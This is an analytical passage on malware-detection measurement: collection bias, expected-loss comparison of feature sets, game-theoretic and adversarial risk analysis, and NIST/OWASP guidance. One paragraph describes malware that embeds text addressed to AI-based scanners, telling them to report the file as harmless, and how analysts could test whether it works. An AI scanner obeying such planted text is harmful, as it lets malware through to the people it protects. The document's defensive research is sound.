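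A percentage reported without its method could therefore mean several things. A company that wants to use the figure should at least find out what counted as a positive result, which files the researchers started with and when they collected them.

### Counting files and counting machines

Malware authors who make a new file for every victim also increase their share of any collection measured by number of files. In the Symantec data, the 31% of families that appeared only as singletons accounted for more than 80% of all malicious singletons. Their share of detections was lower because each singleton was on only one machine. Another 60% of families never appeared as singletons, and their files reached more machines.

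In the invented example below, two malware families infect separate sets of machines. Family A is packed and infects many programs on each machine it reaches. Family B isn't packed and spreads identical copies widely.

| | Family A, packed | Family B, not packed | Packed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different files | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Detections, one per file per machine | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |
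| Machines infected | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |

Family A has 30 files on each of its 30 machines, and each of family B's files is on 20 machines. A study that collected one copy of each file would report that 90% of malware was packed, although packed malware reached only 1.5% of the infected machines. Both percentages are correct, but only the second measures how widely packed malware spread across machines. A company that used the first to plan its defences would spend most of its effort on a family that reached few of its machines.

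If a detector checks each file once and shares the verdict across the company, the number of different files determines how many decisions it makes. The number of machines is a better measure of how far the damage could spread.

### Which malware reaches a collection

Researchers can count only the malware that someone has identified. Let p be the true share of malware that is packed, d₁ the probability that a packed sample enters the collection and d₂ the probability for an unpacked one. The share of packed files in the collection is then

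p d₁ / (p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂).

Suppose half of all malware is packed, and antivirus products detect 40% of packed samples and 80% of the others. If only detected files enter the collection, packed files will make up 33% of it. The technique that evades detection best will look less common than it is. If the products miss every sample that uses a particular technique, it won't appear at all.

The bias can also go the other way. The LightGBM model from the 2019 contest caught more malware after packing with UPX (88%) than before (67%). If half of all malware was packed this way and a collection contained only the malware that model caught, packed files would make up 57% of it. The size and direction of the error depend on the detector, so there is no standard correction.

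Waiting for antivirus labels to settle helps with some of this. Ceschin and colleagues report that settling may take 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears. A file that looks benign on its first day may have a malware label a month later, as happened with the evasive files that Joyce and colleagues tested. But if every product keeps missing the same technique, files that use it never get that label, even when sixty products scan them.

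Malware family labels change too. Products often give a new sample a generic name first and a more specific one later, and different companies use different names. A researcher who collects labels too early may put unrelated samples in one family or split one family into several, which changes the family's apparent share.

Some dataset creators label samples by their source instead of using antivirus labels. They may assume that everything from a blacklist is malicious, or that everything in an app store is harmless. Ceschin and colleagues warn that apps from well-known sources sometimes contain malware. If that malware is labeled benign, researchers will undercount the techniques it uses, and a classifier may learn to treat them as normal.

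Researchers can also distort the shares after collection if they ignore dates when removing files to balance malicious and benign samples. A family that was common in one month may then almost disappear from that month. Keeping the same proportion of each family in each period avoids this. The Symantec data is also limited because it comes from people who used one company's products and agreed to share information. Their computers may not resemble those of a hospital or a factory.

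### Testing before release, and language models

Before starting a campaign, attackers can use testing services to check privately whether antivirus products recognise their malware. Police seized one of these services, AVCheck, in 2025. The services give prompt feedback on each attempt, which Facebook's spam detector tries to withhold. An attacker can modify the file, test it again and release it only when enough products pass it, without knowing anything about the products' features or gradients.

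The existence of such a service is good evidence that attackers try to evade detectors, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. A file that passes today may be detected next week, after the products have updated, or by run-time monitoring that the test didn't include. To measure success, an investigator would have to match files tested on the service with later infections.

Testing also makes the bias in collections worse. Attackers can discard the versions that products detect, so the malware that reaches victims is more evasive than a random selection of what its authors wrote. Older samples in a public collection may therefore be easier to detect than new ones were on the day they were released.

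Malware authors have also begun using language models to rewrite code, and some malware contains text addressed to AI-based scanners, such as an instruction to report the file as harmless. Such text shows an attempt to influence a scanner. Finding the file on a victim's computer would show that someone had used it in an attack. To show that the text worked, an analyst would need to scan the file with and without the text and find that only the version with the text passed.

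A test of rewritten malware likewise has to check that the new program keeps its malicious function and evades a detector that caught the original. Counting different versions isn't enough, since most malware files were already unique to one machine in 2012, long before language models could write useful code. The effect on a classifier depends on which features the rewriting changes. If a model only renames variables in a script, a detector that records the script's actions should be little affected. A model that finds another way to do the same job may also affect features that earlier tools didn't change.

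## Weighing frequency, prevalence and impact

A company can use frequency, prevalence and impact to choose between a feature set that catches more ordinary malware and one that catches more padded malware. Ceschin and colleagues don't say how to combine the three. Risk analysts usually calculate the expected loss from each option and choose the option with the lowest.

### From attack types to an expected loss

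The assessment has six steps:

1. List the attack types that could change the features, and include unmodified malware as a type of its own.
2. Remove any type that the deployment makes impossible. A company without a sandbox can ignore sandbox avoidance, for example. Signature checks alone rarely justify removing padding, because attackers can pad malware before they sign it.
3. Estimate the frequency, prevalence and impact of each remaining type.
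4. Set every candidate classifier to the same false positive rate, then measure its detection rate on each type.
5. Add up the expected losses for each feature set.
6. Retrain without each group of features in turn, and measure what the group contributes with and without an attack.

The expected loss over a given period is

L = Σₜ (Fₜ × Pₜ × Mₜ × Iₜ) + N × a × C.

The sum covers every attack type t, including unmodified malware. For each type, Fₜ is the frequency, Pₜ the prevalence, Iₜ the impact and Mₜ the miss rate (1 minus the detection rate). The last term is the cost of false alarms, where N is the number of benign files scanned, a the false positive rate and C the cost of one false alarm.

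A published attack success rate s leaves out the share m of malware that the classifier missed before the attack, so the miss rate under attack is m + (1 − m)s.

The company should use its own benign files to set the false positive rate. Otherwise, a company whose staff use a lot of packed software would get far more false alarms than it planned for. In the experiment by Bettaieb and colleagues, a classifier that rarely flagged ordinary benign files flagged 94% of packed benign files.

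Retraining matters in the last step because the remaining features can partly compensate for the missing group. Each retrained model also needs a new threshold to keep the false positive rate the same. If two groups contain much the same information, removing only one may change little, so it's worth removing both together as well.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Feature set A includes file size and byte statistics, which change when a file is padded, and set B leaves them out. Classifiers using either set have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

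| Feature set | Unmodified malware detected | Padded malware detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 40% |
| B | 93% | 92% |

The company receives 1,000 malicious files a month, and 100 of them are padded. Padded and unpadded files can both run on every machine, so each kind has a prevalence of 1. A missed file of either kind costs $1,000 on average.

Set A misses 2% of the 900 unmodified files and 60% of the 100 padded ones, or 18 + 60 = 78 files. Set B misses 63 + 8 = 71. The expected losses are $78,000 for Set A and $71,000 for Set B. If the company also scans 100,000 benign files and each false alarm costs $20, false alarms add $2,000 to both totals. They don't affect the choice, because the false positive rates are equal.

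Set B is set A with one group of features removed and the classifier retrained, so the example also shows that group's effect. Including the group raises detection of unmodified malware by 5 percentage points but lowers detection of padded malware by 52.

To find where the choice changes, let q be the padded share of all malware. B has the lower loss when

0.07(1 − q) + 0.08q < 0.02(1 − q) + 0.60q.

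Moving the terms for unmodified malware to the left and those for padded malware to the right gives

0.05(1 − q) < 0.52q,

so 0.05 < 0.57q, and q must exceed 0.05 / 0.57, or about 8.8%.

Now let r be the expected loss from a padded file that the classifier misses, divided by the loss from an unmodified one. The right-hand side becomes 0.52rq, and B is better when

q > 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.52r).

If a missed padded file causes five times the loss of a missed unpadded file, r is 5. If the losses are equal but an integrity policy blocks nine in ten padded files, r is 0.1. The table shows the losses from missed malware when 10% of malware is padded.

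| Situation | Loss with A | Loss with B | B is better when the padded share exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal costs, no policy | $78,000 | $71,000 | 8.8% |
| Missed padded files cost five times as much | $318,000 | $103,000 | 1.9% |
| Policy blocks nine in ten padded files, equal costs | $24,000 | $63,800 | 49% |

The 49% figure assumes that the policy blocks no unmodified malware. If it blocks nine in ten malicious files, modified and unmodified alike, all losses fall to a tenth and the break-even share returns to 8.8%. A policy that blocks unsigned programs may work this way, since it stops unsigned malware whether or not it has been padded.

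The company could also choose wrongly if it relies on its logs, because they count only the malware it detected. If it already uses set A, the logs will show 882 unmodified files and 40 padded ones. The padded share would appear to be 4.3%, which is below the break-even share, so the company would keep A. Dividing each count by A's detection rate for that kind of file gives 900 unmodified files and 100 padded ones. The true padded share is therefore 10%, which makes B the better choice. This correction works only if the padded files in the test resemble the ones attackers send.

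### Counting each quantity once

Analysts can easily count the same protection twice. Suppose 600 padded and 400 unmodified malicious files reach the company, and its integrity policy blocks 540 of the padded ones. B is the better choice because 60% of the files that arrive are padded, which is above the 49% threshold. If an analyst counts files after the policy has acted, 60 of the remaining 460 are padded, or 13%. That count already reflects the policy, so the analyst should compare it with the 8.8% threshold, and B is still better. An analyst who compares 13% with 49% counts the policy's effect twice and wrongly chooses A.

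Other defences can also be counted twice. If run-time monitoring stops half of the malware that the classifier misses, the analyst can halve either the miss rate or the impact, but not both. A file that is both packed and padded should also count under only one type. If that combination is common, it needs its own row and test.

The calculation can also leave out malware by mistake. In the office network described earlier, sandbox avoidance can help an attacker on only 50 of 200 machines, so its prevalence is 25%. If 400 files that use it arrive, spread evenly across the network, 100 reach those machines. The other 300 are still malware, and the static scanner may miss them, so they belong in the row for unmodified malware. Padded files that an integrity policy blocks need not be added to that row, because they cause no further loss.

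The calculation for sandbox avoidance also assumes that attackers send files to all machines equally. If they send half the files to the 50 machines with payroll and customer records, the calculation should use 50%. The impact should be the loss on those machines, not the average for the whole company.

Adding up losses file by file makes sense only if each missed file does separate damage. An attacker who sends ten versions of the same ransomware may need only one to get through. If each version has an independent 8% chance of evading the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. If each has a 60% chance, at least one is almost certain to succeed. In such cases, the company should count campaigns instead of files and use the probability that a campaign succeeds.

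### Why F1 scores don't average, and what to do with uncertain inputs

Detection rates can be averaged using the formula's weights. When 10% of malware is padded, set A detects 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2% of all malware, which matches the 922 files it catches out of 1,000.

F1 scores can't be averaged this way because they include false positives, which don't belong to any attack type. Suppose set A produces 100 false positives. Its F1 is 0.937 on the unmodified malware and 0.333 on the padded malware, which gives a weighted average of 0.877, but its F1 on all the files together is 0.912. The average is too low because it counts the same 100 false positives against both groups. An analyst who has only F1 scores needs to get the underlying counts.

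Most inputs to the formula are rough estimates and should be given as ranges. Suppose the padded share is between 2% and 15%, and a missed padded file costs between one and five times as much as an unmodified one. Either set could then be better. In the case most favourable to A, choosing B costs an extra $38,600 for every 1,000 malicious files. In the case most favourable to B, choosing A costs an extra $347,500. If these were the only two cases, A would be the better choice only if its favourable case were more than nine times as likely as B's.

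Each comparison should apply the same assumptions to both feature sets. If 10% of malware is padded and the monthly total is between 1,000 and 3,000 files, A misses 78 to 234 and B misses 71 to 213. B misses fewer files than A at every total, even though these ranges overlap.

Test results are uncertain too, and small differences take the largest tests to measure. With only 200 unmodified malicious files for each set, A's true lead on them could be from about 1 to 9 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the break-even share could be from about 2% to 15%. With 5,000 files, the range for the break-even share narrows to about 7.5% to 10%. Sampling error matters less for the 52-point difference on padded files because it is small compared with that difference.

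### When attackers respond to the choice

Past frequency can mislead because attackers may change their methods once they discover what a classifier misses. If the company chooses set A because padding is rare today, attackers can learn by trial and error that padding defeats A, and padding may then become common as a result.

Game theory includes this response in the calculation. In the simplest version, the defender chooses a feature set, the attacker chooses the best technique against it, and the defender picks the set that leaves the attacker worst off. The attacker's best technique against either set is padding, which succeeds 60% of the time against A and 8% against B. The defender therefore chooses B, however rare padding is now. If attackers never adopt padding, the company will miss 7% of malware with B instead of 2% with A.

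This worst-case method depends heavily on which attack types are on the list. Suppose the company adds packing, and A misses 50% of packed malware while B misses 70%.

| Feature set | Missed, unmodified | Missed, padded | Missed, packed | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 7% | 8% | 70% | 70% |

The worst-case method now chooses A. An attack type that is impossible in the deployment could cause the same reversal, so removing such types matters even more here than in a frequency-weighted calculation. The method also ignores effort, though an attack that takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker shouldn't determine the result. MITRE's scores can help identify techniques that are hard to adopt, but they are only ranks, so the formula can't use them as amounts of effort.

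The defender can do slightly better by choosing between the two feature sets at random for each file. Using A 86% of the time and B 14% gives a miss rate of about 53% for both padded and packed malware, which is lower than the worst-case miss rate of either set alone. However, an attacker who can resubmit a file gets a new chance to evade detection each time.

A company can also assume that only some attackers adapt. Suppose 2% of malware is padded today, and let s be the share of malware whose authors will switch to whatever works best against the chosen set. Without packing on the list, B is better when

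0.52s > 0.0386(1 − s),

where 0.0386 is A's current advantage in average miss rate. The break-even value of s is about 7%. Padding is far too rare today to justify B on past frequency, but B becomes the better choice if the company expects more than about one in fourteen malicious files to come from attackers who adapt.

### Adversarial risk analysis

These games assume the defender knows what the attacker wants and believes. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as a response to this problem. Conventional risk analysis can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically, while standard game theory assumes both sides share knowledge they would normally keep secret. Adversarial risk analysis takes one side's point of view and treats the opponent's decision as uncertain.

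Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied this idea to classifiers. Their method, ACRA, considers what a file or message might have looked like before an attacker changed it. For an observed item x′, it flags the item when

Σₓ P(x → x′) p(x | malicious) > t.

The sum covers every possible original x, including x′ itself. P(x → x′) is the probability that an attacker with x would turn it into x′, and p(x | malicious) is how common x is among unaltered malicious items. The threshold t depends on how common x′ is among benign items, how common malicious items are overall, and how harmful each kind of error is. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and half of all items are malicious, t is p(x′ | benign).

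Suppose a message contains a suspicious phrase and the harmless word "meeting". Such messages make up 0.1% of unaltered spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter would let them through. But another 2% of unaltered spam has the phrase without the word. If spammers would add the word to half of those messages and leave the rest of their spam unchanged, messages with both would make up 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.1% of spam. That is above 0.4%, so ACRA flags the message.

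To estimate P(x → x′), ACRA assumes that the attacker picks the change with the highest expected benefit, after allowing for its cost and the chance of detection. The defender doesn't know the attacker's exact values, so the method draws plausible values at random, finds the best attack for each draw and counts how often that attack changes x to x′. A defender who knows little about the attacker can draw from wider distributions.

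Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. The features recorded whether each of 54 words was present, and the simulated spammer could add at most one word. ACRA was more than 90% accurate on the attacked mail. An ordinary naive Bayes filter did considerably worse on the same mail, and was less accurate even on unaltered mail than ACRA was under attack.

ACRA raised fewer false alarms partly because its model of spammers predicted that they would alter nearly every message. This made ACRA less likely to flag a legitimate email that resembled unaltered spam, since a spammer would probably have changed it. In the main experiment, the simulated spammers behaved much as the model predicted. If real spammers often left their messages unaltered, ACRA could let ordinary spam through for the same reason.

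The researchers also tested cases where the defender is wrong about the attacker's beliefs. When the attacker behaved almost as expected, ACRA and the game-theoretic solution performed about equally well, as long as ACRA didn't assume too much uncertainty. As the attacker departed further from expectations, ACRA performed better than the game-theoretic solution, with accuracy above 87% in every combination tested. This is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, although the attacker differed from the model in only one respect.

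ACRA can also require a lot of computation. With 54 yes-or-no features and no limit on changes, an attacker has 2⁵⁴ possible versions of each message, or about 18 quadrillion. The researchers made the method practical by letting the attacker add only a few words and by sampling the possible originals instead of checking them all. A malware classifier with thousands of features would need similar restrictions, which could exclude important attacks.

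### Applying the method to malware

Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, adapted the method to Windows malware. They used a public tool that replaces some of a program's instructions with equivalent ones, which changes static features but is meant to preserve behaviour. Altering the malware this way reduced the accuracy of an ordinary naive Bayes classifier by about 31%. Their version of adversarial risk analysis was more accurate than naive Bayes on the altered files.

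They also replaced the usual scoring, which counts both kinds of error equally, with one that reflects impact. A correct verdict scores 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed malicious file −5. If p is the probability that a file is malicious, flagging it has an expected score of p and passing it has an expected score of (1 − p) − 5p. Flagging is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%, instead of the usual 50%. The new method also did better under this scoring. When unequal penalties change the threshold like this, feature sets may have different false positive rates, so the false-alarm term no longer cancels out.

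The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show that the method is ready for use. Before any attack, the basic classifier wrongly flagged 21% of benign files in the newer of two datasets, and there were only 542 benign files in total. The researchers tried many settings and reported the best results, which may overstate the gain on new files. They also assumed that an attacker could only add features, but the tool replaces instructions, so it can remove features too.

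### Worst-case training and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for the single most damaging change within some limit. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that this is an extreme case of a more general method, in which the classifier trains on a probability distribution of possible attacks. If the distribution puts all its weight on the worst attack and training produces a single best model, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. A company could instead base the distribution on observed attack frequencies, with extra weight for attacks it expects to become more common.

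Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack that weren't in it. This would be valuable for malware detection, but a company would still need to test it on working files. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) offers a mathematical way to estimate a trained model's risk under several possible attacks, including some that its training didn't cover, though someone still has to think of each attack first.

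Protection against strong attacks usually reduces accuracy on unmodified data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off for the three kinds of defence they consider most resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most common verdict over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification (which proves that certain changes can't alter a verdict). The loss can be large. The detection rate of Incer and colleagues' monotone detector was about 13 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary one, and Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce this loss.

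Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against robustness when comparing defences. If one feature set is worse than another on both, the company can reject it without estimating any frequencies. Sets A and B each do better on one measure, so the plot can't rank them. Ranking them requires weights, including a separate weight for each attack type if there are several.

A defence must also work against attacks that nobody foresaw. A company can partly test this by leaving out one attack type while it chooses features and trains the classifier, then measuring how well the classifier detects that type. Repeating the test for each type shows how much the result depends on having anticipated the attack. In the PDF experiments, for example, detectors that resisted the attack used in training often failed completely against another.

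### What NIST and OWASP rate

NIST's report defines risk by how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. This is close to combining frequency with impact, but the report classifies attacks by properties such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. It also puts outside its scope how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system, given the attacks and the limits of available defences.

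Some of NIST's examples include figures, but they don't supply the missing weights. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. This figure covers only one company and combines masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. It counts attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded, and it isn't directly about malware.

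The *AI Exchange*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, comes closer to a procedure by telling organisations to identify their risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, choose a response, decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and keep reassessing it. This fits the loss formula well, but "likelihood" could mean the chance that an attack arrives or the chance that it succeeds. A company should separate the two, because changing the features affects the miss rate directly, while the number of attacks changes only if attackers respond.

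OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023) has a section on risk factors for its first entry, "Input Manipulation Attack". That category is too broad for choosing features because it includes both padding and packing, which affect different measurements. OWASP's *Threats through use* describes the possible impact of evasion just as broadly, with examples ranging from failed fraud detection to safety problems and legal liability.

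The NIST and OWASP guidance can therefore help a company list threats and organise its assessment, but the company can't use a general rating for evasion to choose between sets A and B. The rating would be the same for both, although the better choice changes when the padded share passes 8.8%. Any rating also needs regular updates, even for a detector with a mathematical proof. Gimenez and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the risk analysis keeps up with what attackers can do.
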